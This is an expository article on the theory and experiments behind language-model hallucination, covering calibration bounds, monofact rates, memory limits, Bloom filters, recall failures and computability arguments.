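The theorem gives no bound below about 330,000 examples. At a million, the bound is much weaker than the 0.1935 from Kalai and Vempala's inequality in the earlier worked example. The difference comes from loose constants in the proof and doesn't mean that models make fewer errors when answering questions. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about 0.21 at a million examples and 0.201 at a hundred million, so the upper and lower limits are close for large datasets.

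Like the monofact rate, the singleton rate is a fraction of examples, not of people. If a million examples give the birthdays of 400,000 people, and 200,000 of those people appear only once, the singleton rate is 0.20, even though half the people are singletons.

The theorem also assumes that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training data. The OpenAI preprint concedes that this is unrealistic and suggests that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. Whether they are higher depends on what users ask about. Users who asked mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the theorem predicts, but users who asked only about Einstein would see hardly any.

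### Why "I don't know" in the training data is not enough

From examples of people abstaining, a model learns to abstain as often as those people did, but they were reporting the limits of their own knowledge. An obituary's writer knows the subject's birthday and states it. A model that has never seen that obituary lacks the date, but if it imitates such writers faithfully, it will state one anyway.

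The calibrated algorithm behind the upper limit memorizes every answer in the training data. If a question's answer isn't there, it outputs "I don't know" with the same probability as the source, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If the source abstains on 30% of birthday questions, the algorithm abstains on about 300 of 1,000 questions about unfamiliar people and answers about 700, of which only about two are correct.

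Abstentions in the training data lower the bound, because they reduce the singleton rate. They remove it only if the source almost never answers a question that the training data leaves unanswered.

A better policy would be to answer only the questions that the training data answered and abstain on the rest. A model following this policy never makes an error, but it abstains more often than the source does. Its δ equals the missing mass, so if both are 0.20, the bound disappears. Pretraining would push a model away from this policy, because a model certain to abstain on an unfamiliar question gives every answer zero probability, and its loss is infinite when the source does answer.

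### Models that represent the matter poorly

Missing information is only one reason for misclassification. A model may also be unable to represent a pattern, however much data it sees. Kalai and colleagues measure this with opt(*G*), the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve with any threshold. Theorem 4 covers questions with exactly one valid response, so that abstaining counts as an error. If every question has at least *C* possible responses, then

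$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(G)$$

The inequality has no δ, so it holds whether or not the model is calibrated. It also applies to questions with only two possible answers, where Theorem 3 gives no useful bound because its second term is 2.

The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, so a response that the model gives probability 0.3 has a 30% chance of passing. On average, the classifier wrongly rejects correct responses at half the model's error rate, and wrongly accepts incorrect ones at no more than that rate divided by *C* − 1. Some threshold must do at least as well as the average, and rearranging gives the theorem.

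The example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Consider two unfinished sentences that both break off after "completely out of" and differ only in their first word, which is "She" in one and "He" in the other. The choices for completing them are "her mind" and "his mind". The model's only context in both cases is the words "out of", so it must give each choice the same probability in both sentences. If it writes "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% on the second, which averages to one half. Any other split gives the same average. This matches the theorem's bound, since *C* is 2 and opt(*G*) is 1/2.

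More text would not help this model choose the right pronoun, even though the choice follows a simple rule. A model with a longer memory gets it right. A wrong birthday is a different kind of error, because a better model can't avoid it by guessing, but one more document could correct it.

In a more recent example from the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot model, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model received the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D. The preprint treats V3's error as a case of a poor model, assuming the two models had similar training data.

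Classification can also fail because a problem takes too much computation. Suppose the question is "What is the decryption of this message?" and the encryption is secure. The encrypted text and the secret key determine the answer, but without the key no efficient program can tell the correct decryption from a random message. Theorem 2 then implies that a calibrated model will nearly always give a wrong decryption whenever the source would have given the right one. If the source always answers, almost all of the model's responses will be errors.

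### Base models and finished assistants

In a talk about the paper, Vempala summarized the main theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate", but added that this couldn't be quite true, because a model could always say "I don't know". Such a model can avoid the bound by having a large δ. For example, if the source abstains on 30% of questions and the model abstains on all of them, δ is 0.7.

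The OpenAI preprint therefore holds that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample to any stronger claim is a system that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated. For arbitrary facts, the theorem implies that a developer must choose between matching the source's answering habits and avoiding errors.

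Not every stage of post-training makes a model less calibrated. Instruction tuning usually minimizes the same loss as pretraining, so the argument for a small δ still applies, with the tuning examples in place of the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions were both fairly well calibrated, while the version that also had preference training was significantly miscalibrated. The researchers measured confidence in answers rather than δ, but the result suggests that an assistant with instruction tuning alone may still be subject to the bound.

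An assistant that escapes the bound isn't necessarily truthful, since a large δ can come from confident guessing as well as from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that survives post-training to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

Abstaining cannot supply the missing answers either. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) analysed a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is at least 1 and the questions are yes-or-no with answers that follow no pattern, the smallest shortfall from a perfect score that any learner can guarantee equals the worst-case expected missing mass. A learner achieves this by answering only the questions it saw answered in training.

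That learner has a list of what it has seen, but a real assistant has to decide whether to answer based on its own confidence, which may be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports a simulation in which a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to lower its error rate to 5%.

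## What happens when the bound's assumptions fail

Both versions of the bound subtract miscalibration, so a developer could in principle lower the bound by deliberately miscalibrating a model. Miao and Kearns tried this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in a journal in February 2026. They first checked whether hallucination rises with the monofact rate.

### Hallucination and the monofact rate

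Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each training example was a fact from the film database IMDb, written as a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model can hallucinate by starting on one fact and switching to another at an item they share. If it switches at a co-star, for example, it may credit the first actor with a film they were never in.

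Miao and Kearns controlled the monofact rate by making a random number of copies of each fact and then drawing 10,000 training examples from these copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, so a few facts had very many copies and most had few. They changed the shape of the distribution to move the monofact rate from about 0 to about 100%. Over that range, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

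These models became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose, which can explain why their hallucination rate rose by only half a percentage point for each point of monofact rate. For a calibrated model, the bound is close to the monofact rate itself. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term in Kalai and Vempala's inequality is about 0.06 at 99% confidence, so a hallucination rate of 50% at a monofact rate of 100% satisfies the inequality only if miscalibration is at least about 0.44.

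Miao and Kearns did not test the inequality quantitatively, because the size of the effect varied too much between models and datasets. In their design, increasing the number of monofacts while the number of examples is fixed also increases the number of distinct facts to learn, which may cause some of the extra errors.

### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

The method repeats some of the training examples. Repetition adds no new facts, so the missing mass stays the same, but the model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts and has less probability left for everything else. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 examples halved hallucination in some cases. Giving extra weight to all 5,000 had no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on relative counts.

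The researchers then fine-tuned four older transformer models, two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. When no data was deliberately repeated, models trained on data with fewer monofacts learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled facts more accurately.

In their main result, Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small at a monofact rate of 27.65% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while hallucination fell by about 40%. Errors on prompted recall, where the model completes a sentence such as "[Name]'s birthday is", stayed near their level when the repetition began. Those errors kept slowly falling in a model trained without repetition, so the method does sacrifice some accuracy.

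The other models responded differently:

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little change |

Most of today's chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 40% figure may not apply to them. The GPT-2 results also show that repeating examples can backfire.

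The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Miao and Kearns write there that repetition significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight configurations (p < 0.01). But the test in their results section compares how miscalibration was distributed across the model's probability levels before and after the repetition, so it shows that repetition changed calibration, not that it reduced hallucination.

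They also propose estimating miscalibration without knowing the source. They group statements by the probability the model gives them, then compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the model's output. In the inequality, they replace miscalibration with $\sqrt{D/2}$, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

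Miao and Kearns's method of estimating miscalibration compares the model with its training data, so it can't work for every model. Consider a model that copies training documents at random. Its shares match those in the training data exactly, so the estimated miscalibration, *D*, is zero and the formula gives a lower bound close to the monofact rate, even though the model never hallucinates. Its real miscalibration is at least the missing mass, but detecting that requires documents the model wasn't trained on. The problem doesn't affect the miscalibration figures in the experiments, because Miao and Kearns built the data source themselves and could use the exact definition of miscalibration.

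A model trained this way may also bring up the repeated facts too often. Miao and Kearns compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. Developers usually remove duplicates to help models generalize. Nobody has shown how much repetition it takes to make a model worse at tasks that require learning a rule, such as arithmetic.

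### Innovation

When repetition works, it does so by making the model say fewer new things. Das and Srivastava prove that a model with any innovation at all, meaning any chance of saying something new, will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. The probability that its hallucination rate is above zero is at least

$$1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

where *K* is again the maximum number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones.

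The proof starts with any unseen statement that the model might produce. At most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, and the regularity assumption makes them all equally likely to be true, so this one is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. Otherwise it is false, and the model hallucinates because it sometimes produces it. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because every false statement is unseen.

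A perfectly calibrated model always innovates if the source can produce even one fact that the training data lacks.

Suppose there are 100 million possible statements, of which 1,000 are true, and a model says something new 10% of the time. Das and Srivastava summarize its choice as "scatter or spike". It could spread that 10% evenly over a million unseen statements, of which at most 1,000 are true, so at least 99.9% of its new statements will be false. Or it could put the whole 10% on a single statement, which would be false with a probability of about 99.999%.

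Combining the two cases shows that the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by *K* + 1, again with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$. Here that lower bound is only about 0.01%, but it holds with near certainty. The paper's other bound, which allows a 1% chance of failure, is 9.99%.

None of these formulas includes the number of training documents, so more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates. More data does reduce the missing mass, which can reduce how often a calibrated model innovates. If the missing mass falls from 20% to 5%, the hallucination rate may fall too, but nearly all of the model's remaining new statements will still be false.

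Das and Srivastava's experiments are small. They first trained simple word-sequence models on lists of biographical facts like those Miao and Kearns used, and the models' innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal. They then trained similar models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked people and four language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely followed the innovation rate. However, a string of words that couldn't be a review is closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood, so the second experiment provides little evidence about hallucination in chatbots.

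Restating a known fact in new words shouldn't count as innovation, so Das and Srivastava used a second version of the measure that ignored outputs very similar in meaning to a training sentence. The pattern was the same.

These results still depend on regularity, meaning that no unseen statement is more than *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. Under that assumption, the chance that an innovating model avoids hallucination is at most $rK/|U|$. In the example, *r* = 100 raises that limit from 0.001% to 0.1%. A model can't be right about new things at a useful rate unless the training data contains much more evidence about which unseen statements are true.

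### When some unseen statements are more plausible

The regularity assumption often fails in science. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention two mathematical results from 2026 to which AI models contributed: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the equations of fluid flow that blows up in finite time. Such discoveries would be nearly impossible if regularity held strictly.

Uzunoglu and colleagues define the frontier as the set of candidate statements that existing data makes plausible but doesn't confirm or refute. The other unseen statements remain regular, and nearly all of them are false.

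Let γ be the average probability that a frontier candidate is true, weighted by how often the model produces it. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier is then

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose half of a model's candidates each have a 60% chance of being true and the other half each have a 20% chance. Then γ is 0.4, and the model should make two discoveries for every three falsehoods. If it produces only the likelier half, γ rises to 0.6 and it should make three discoveries for every two falsehoods. A model that produces only candidates with a 90% chance would make nine discoveries per falsehood, but existing data had almost settled whether those candidates were true.

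The full ratio of falsehoods to discoveries is worse, because a model also produces new statements outside the frontier, and nearly all of these are false. If 20% of a model's statements are new and 40% of those fall outside the frontier, frontier candidates make up 12% of its output. With γ at 0.5, about 6% of its output is discoveries and 14% is falsehoods.

Since discoveries also come from the missing mass, the monofact rate limits them too. As before, every candidate's probability of being true lies between α and β. Let ρ be the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that the model never gives a frontier candidate and a seen statement the same probability or, if probabilities are grouped, never puts them in the same group. For a calibrated model and a large training set, the expected share of discoveries in its output is then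 roughly between α(1 − ρ) times the monofact rate and β times the monofact rate. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5, ρ = 0.4 and a monofact rate of 0.2, the range is roughly 3% to 10%. Miscalibration widens it in both directions.

### Experiments on discovery

To test whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, on two scientific tasks.

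In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the composition removed, and had to propose the exact formula. The training data came from a November 2024 snapshot of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot. In the genomics task, the model had to find a single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

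"Monofact" has a looser meaning here than in the theorem. In the materials task, it is a combination of elements that occurs in only one training example, and in the genomics task, it is a DNA sequence that doesn't overlap much with any other. The experiments therefore vary how often the model sees similar examples rather than how often it sees the same fact.

Discoveries increased with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of materials after training with no monofacts and 27.8% after training on monofacts alone. Removing the crystal structure from the input lowered these figures to 13.9% and 20.6% but left the gain almost unchanged. Giving the model more time to reason raised the number of discoveries, and the trend remained.

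More monofacts usually mean more varied training data, which might explain the gain in discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by keeping the training data fixed at 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations of elements while changing how many combinations occurred once. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns' experiments on hallucination have no such control.

Calibration also mattered. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on its second-stage data three or five times instead of once, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and extra monofacts no longer led to more discoveries. This fits Miao and Kearns' account of repetition, in which a model that concentrates on what it has seen generates fewer new statements, including true ones.

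The theory predicts that discoveries and hallucinations increase together, and they did when the test materials came from the same snapshot as the training data. But on the later materials, hallucination fell as the monofact rate rose. At every monofact rate, 98% to 99% of the model's proposals in that test were new, so more discoveries had to mean fewer falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in data, because the monofact rate estimates what is missing from the source of the training data and is a poor guide to a different source. The same caution applies to a chatbot whose users ask about things its training data seldom covered.

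The counts of falsehoods are probably too high, since a proposal counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded answer exactly. A different formula with the same properties would have counted as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so the theory can't yet predict how many discoveries a given model will make.

### Errors in the training data and unfamiliar questions

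Relaxing the regularity assumption can make hallucination rarer than the original bound allows. The bound also assumes error-free training data. Without that assumption, hallucination can be more common, because a model that only repeats its training data will repeat the errors too. Common misconceptions and conspiracy theories may appear thousands of times in the data, so the monofact rate does not account for them. OpenAI's researchers note that post-training reduces some errors of this type.

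A model can also make errors when a question is unlike the text it learned from. The OpenAI preprint gives the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training data and may lead some models to answer incorrectly. Answering it requires no further facts, because the answer follows from the meaning of "pound".

### What "must" means

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound applies to a calibrated model that makes statements about arbitrary facts. Suppose a woman's birthday is missing from the training data, but her twin brother's is included. Her birthday is no longer arbitrary, because the model can infer it from his. The inference will usually be right, but twins are sometimes born on either side of midnight.

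Without such a clue, the model can still avoid the bound by abstaining or by repeating only what it saw in training, which usually makes it less well calibrated. But a model that only repeated its training data could not work out the twin's birthday or make a scientific discovery.

These ways of avoiding the bound have different drawbacks, and a useful assistant would probably combine them by stating what it had learned, making inferences where the evidence was good enough, and abstaining on the rest. Repeating only what the training data contained also requires the model to have retained it. If a model hasn't retained a birthday, it may have to guess, even if the date appeared in its training data many times.

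## The bound from limited memory

Even a model with billions of parameters can store only a limited number of facts it can't work out from other facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study the errors that remain when memory is the only limit. They assume a closed world, in which the training data contains no errors and every statement not on a list of known facts counts as false. No true statement is missing from the data, so the missing mass is zero and a model with enough memory would make no errors. Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory minimizes a standard training loss by accepting every fact and some false statements.

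### Bloom filters

The model has to judge whether a plausible statement is on the list, which is a membership test. Bloom filters, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, perform such tests in less space than the list itself would take. A Bloom filter is a row of *m* bits that all start at 0.

1. To store an item, a program applies *k* hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn the item into *k* scattered positions in the row. It sets the bits at those positions to 1.
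2. To test an item, the program looks at that item's *k* positions. If any bit is 0, the item can't be on the list. If they are all 1, the filter accepts the item.

Items on the list always pass. Other items sometimes pass too, because the stored items happen to have set all of their bits. With *n* stored items, the chance of this is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

For example, with ten bits per item and seven hash functions, about 0.8% of the items that aren't on the list pass.

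Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, found that the errors of one component in a small language model fit this formula almost perfectly. That component checks whether a word has already appeared in the current text, whereas Guo and Li's theory is about facts stored in a model's parameters.

### The memory needed for each fact

In Guo and Li's version of the test, the model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. They measure memory as the number of bits of information the parameters carry about which statements are on the list, which can be far less than the size of the model.

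The theorem applies to a long list of facts drawn at random from a much larger set of plausible statements. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution for non-facts. The memory needed per fact is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

If we know only the model's average error, the bound is the smallest divergence that any scores with that much error could have. Guo and Li also prove that this minimum is achievable in the limit of long lists.

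Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to every fact and to 1% of non-facts, and a score of 0 to the rest. A fact is 100 times as likely as a non-fact to get 0.9, so the model needs at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per fact. In general, if a share *q* of non-facts get the same score as the facts, the model needs at least log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact. A Bloom filter with the same 1% error rate needs about 9.6 bits per fact, so it is not the most compact design.

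A counting argument explains the formula. Each memory state accepts a fixed set of statements, roughly a fraction *q* of all the plausible ones. A state works only for lists of facts that lie entirely inside its set. A list of *n* random facts lies inside a given set with probability about $q^n$, so covering every possible list takes at least $1/q^n$ different states. Distinguishing that many states takes *n* log₂(1/*q*) bits.

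### Why no confidence threshold removes the errors

We might expect a model with limited memory to give doubtful statements a middling score, so that a developer could filter them out. Guo and Li show that this isn't the best use of memory under log-loss, where the penalty for a score *x* is −ln *x* on a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) on a non-fact. If the average penalties are $\varepsilon_K$ on facts and $\varepsilon_N$ on non-facts, the scores that need the least memory are:

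- $x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}$ for every fact
- the same $x^*$ for a share $q = \varepsilon_N / (-\ln(1 - x^*))$ of non-facts
- 0 for all other non-facts

With penalties of 0.105 and 0.023, $x^*$ is 0.9 and *q* is 1%, as in the example above. The best model uses its memory to rule out as many false statements as it can. It can't distinguish the remaining false statements from facts, so it gives them the same score as facts.

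A threshold at or below 0.9 then accepts every fact and 1% of the false statements, and a higher threshold rejects everything. No other procedure that uses only the score can better distinguish facts from false statements.

The theorem only requires the two scores to be equal, although Guo and Li describe these errors as high-confidence. The size of the shared score depends on the mix of statements in training. With *q* at 1% and equal weight on facts and non-facts, log-loss is lowest when the shared score is about 0.99. If non-facts had much more weight, the best shared score would be low, so real facts would get low scores too.

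A model can also save memory by forgetting facts. Guo and Li prove a second result for any system that simply accepts or rejects each statement. If it rejects a share *a* of facts and accepts a share *b* of non-facts, the memory needed per fact is

$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}$$

With the same 6.6 bits per fact, the best possible combinations include:

| Facts rejected | Non-facts accepted |
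|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.0025% |

In a chatbot, rejecting a fact could mean refusing a question that the training data answered. Forgetting half the facts cuts false acceptances by a factor of 400, which may be a worthwhile tradeoff where invented statements do serious harm. But log-loss discourages this tradeoff, because the penalty for giving a real fact a score of 0 is infinite. A developer also can't make the tradeoff afterwards by setting a threshold if facts and false statements already have the same score.

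Guo and Li add that a system can avoid accepting any false statements only if it has unlimited memory or rejects everything. This holds in the limit where the set of plausible statements grows without bound. For a finite set, perfect accuracy requires a finite amount of memory.

### An illustration with ten million cases

Suppose there are 10 million real cases among $10^{15}$ plausible citations, and the real ones follow no pattern. These numbers are only an illustration, not an estimate of how many cases exist. If the system never rejects a real case, the minimum memory is as follows:

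| Memory per case | Total memory | False citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 12.5 MB | about 980 billion |
| 20 bits | 25 MB | about 950 million |
| 25 bits | 31 MB | about 25 million |
| 28 bits | 35 MB | almost none |

At 20 bits, the system rejects more than 99.9999% of false citations, yet the false citations it accepts outnumber real cases by about 95 to 1. A model that picked at random from the citations it accepts would be wrong about 99% of the time.

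An exact list needs about 28 bits per case, which is enough to specify any choice of 10 million citations from $10^{15}$. The formula log₂(1/*q*) gives a higher figure of 50 bits per case, or about 62 MB in total, for reducing the expected number of false citations to about one, because it is accurate only while the accepted false statements far outnumber the facts. A filter that Guo and Li construct from hash functions does need 50 bits per case, and its memory use doesn't depend on the number of plausible statements.

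With 25 MB, a system could instead keep an exact list of about 7 million cases and reject everything else. It would never accept a false citation, but it would fail to recognize 3 million real ones.

All these amounts are tiny compared with the size of a modern chatbot, so size can't explain why a large model would fail to store such a list. The relevant limit is how much memory goes to facts of this type during training.

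### How much memory training provides

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge models retained from synthetic biographies. After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the exact list of cases would take up 140 million parameters, or 2% of a model with 7 billion. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

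Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter with only 100 exposures per fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed in seven times as much text with no useful knowledge, it fell by a further factor of 20. At that capacity, the list of cases would need about 5.6 billion parameters. Adding a marker to the useful text, much like a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

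Repetition also mattered in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), where a model memorized almost no facts accurately in fewer than 35 passes through the data. Most pretraining uses only a few passes, so a rare fact may never appear that many times.

Guo and Li give two reasons why a real model's memory for arbitrary facts may be small. Developers use techniques such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small, to reduce memorization of noise. These techniques may also reduce memorization of arbitrary facts, which look much like noise. Grammar and other regularities also take up some of the same capacity. Because they are useful in almost every sentence, learning them lowers the training loss more than learning one obscure fact does. But Guo and Li do not measure this memory in any commercial chatbot, so their theorem can't yet predict a chatbot's error rate.

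### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each training step included all the real strings and an equal number of fresh false ones.

As predicted, many false strings got the same high scores as real ones, especially when the scores for real strings were tightly concentrated. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the models' error levels. In separate runs, it exceeded the minimum by 12% to 20% when real strings were rare and by 40% to 45% when they made up 30% of all possible strings.

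The excess shows how close the scores came to the most economical pattern, but it is a poor measure of how many errors the models made. In one run, the minimum was 1.61 bits per string, which corresponds to accepting about 33% of false strings. When the researchers gave errors on real strings four times as much weight, the minimum fell to 1.31 bits, which corresponds to accepting about 40%. Pushing a model to recognize every fact can therefore lead it to accept more falsehoods, and Guo and Li recommend more emphasis on rejecting false statements during training.

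The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li fine-tuned it on 10,000 facts with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit numbers. In others they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, taken from the Open Library catalogue. To make a false ISBN, the researchers kept the first four digits of a real one, chose the next eight at random and recalculated the final check digit. (Some of these may belong to real books outside the 10,000, but in a closed world they count as false.)

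Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not measurably change how efficiently it used memory. In one ISBN run, the divergence was 3.44 bits per fact. Allowing for the excess, this corresponds to accepting roughly 12% to 14% of false ISBNs. An exact list would have needed roughly 18 bits per ISBN.

The fine-tuned models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the small transformers. Guo and Li attribute this to LoRA, which can make only limited changes to the model. The fine-tuned models are an example of large models with little memory available for a particular set of facts.

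These experiments support the predicted pattern of scores, but in an artificial task. The models were given thousands of labeled falsehoods and only had to judge strings. Pretraining supplies no such labels, and a chatbot mostly writes its own statements. A model that judges statements poorly can still write reliably if it sticks to a few facts that it has stored well. Real statements also follow patterns that let a model reject some false ones without memorizing anything, and a system that can search an external database doesn't need to store the list in its parameters.

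### Frequency and recall

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, also attribute hallucination to limited capacity, but they focus on which facts a model learns. In their theory, a model that minimizes its loss allocates capacity to frequent facts first and almost none to facts below a cutoff frequency, which is lower for larger models.

They tested this on synthetic biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however long it trained. A fact can therefore appear hundreds of times and still be beyond the model's capacity, and the monofact rate would not count it. Pan and colleagues found a similar cutoff in models trained on real web text, where small models did poorly on questions about rarely mentioned subjects.

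A frequency cutoff explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it states a false one instead of saying "I don't know". Guo and Li's result addresses the second question, but only for models rewarded in training for scoring statements accurately.

Models may also make errors because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage from the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact.

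GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but directly recalled only 63.3% of those. The gap is partly due to the definitions, since a fact counted as stored after one successful completion but as not known after one failed question.

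Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning adds nothing to a model's parameters, so a shortage of memory can't explain the errors on those facts. This is consistent with Guo and Li's theorem, because their ideal model also stores every fact and errs by accepting false statements. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so models may have stored a much smaller share of more obscure ones.

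## Proofs from computability and language learning

Better data, more memory and better recall can all reduce hallucination. The claim that nothing could eliminate it usually rests on a proof about what computer programs can compute. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) gave the best-known proof of this kind in *Hallucination is Inevitable*.

### The diagonal argument

In their setting, a ground truth function gives every question exactly one correct answer. A model is a program that always produces some answer. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

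Suppose there are four models and four yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model D | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold on the diagonal. If that row is the truth, every model gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for an endless list of models and questions, as long as a program can generate the list. Xu and colleagues enter each stage of a model's training as a separate row, so more training doesn't help. The truth function is also computable, because a program outside the list can run the relevant model and change its answer.

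In a variation of this argument, every model in the list makes infinitely many errors. The correct answer to question *n* now differs from the answers of all the first *n* models, so the tenth model is wrong about question 10 and every question after it. The argument also works for a list containing only one model, so for any model there is a truth function that it gets wrong infinitely often.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar proof to argue that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

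The diagonal argument defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers, whereas real facts, such as Einstein's birthday, don't depend on what a model outputs. For any finite list of questions, some program can answer every one correctly by storing the answers. The argument therefore can't show that a model must get any particular fact wrong. It proves that some inputs lead to wrong answers, but it doesn't establish how often anyone would type one.

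The definition of hallucination also requires a model to match the whole truth function. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) object in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this makes impossibility much easier to prove. For example, if the truth can be any endless sequence of 0s and 1s, no model can reliably predict the next digit from the ones before it.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model never hallucinates if it never answers questions outside its training data. They also acknowledge that their theorem about single models doesn't apply to a system that gets information from a search engine or database, and that their work doesn't explain errors on problems a model can solve.

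They also give examples of tasks that models fail because they don't have enough time. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two letters. For 40 letters there are about 1.1 trillion such strings, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must eventually fail. This limit on computation is real but unrelated to knowing facts.

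### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, for any truth function and any target above zero, a large enough training set will almost certainly bring the probability of hallucination below the target. They assume that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions and that every training answer is acceptable.

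Their proof uses a program that memorizes every training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. As the training set grows, the chance that the next question is new falls towards zero.

This result is compatible with the diagonal argument, which concerns the number of questions a model answers wrongly, regardless of how often people ask them. Suzuki and colleagues also prove a stronger negative result: there is a single truth function on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute that function, because the program would itself be a model without errors. Their positive result still holds for this function. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

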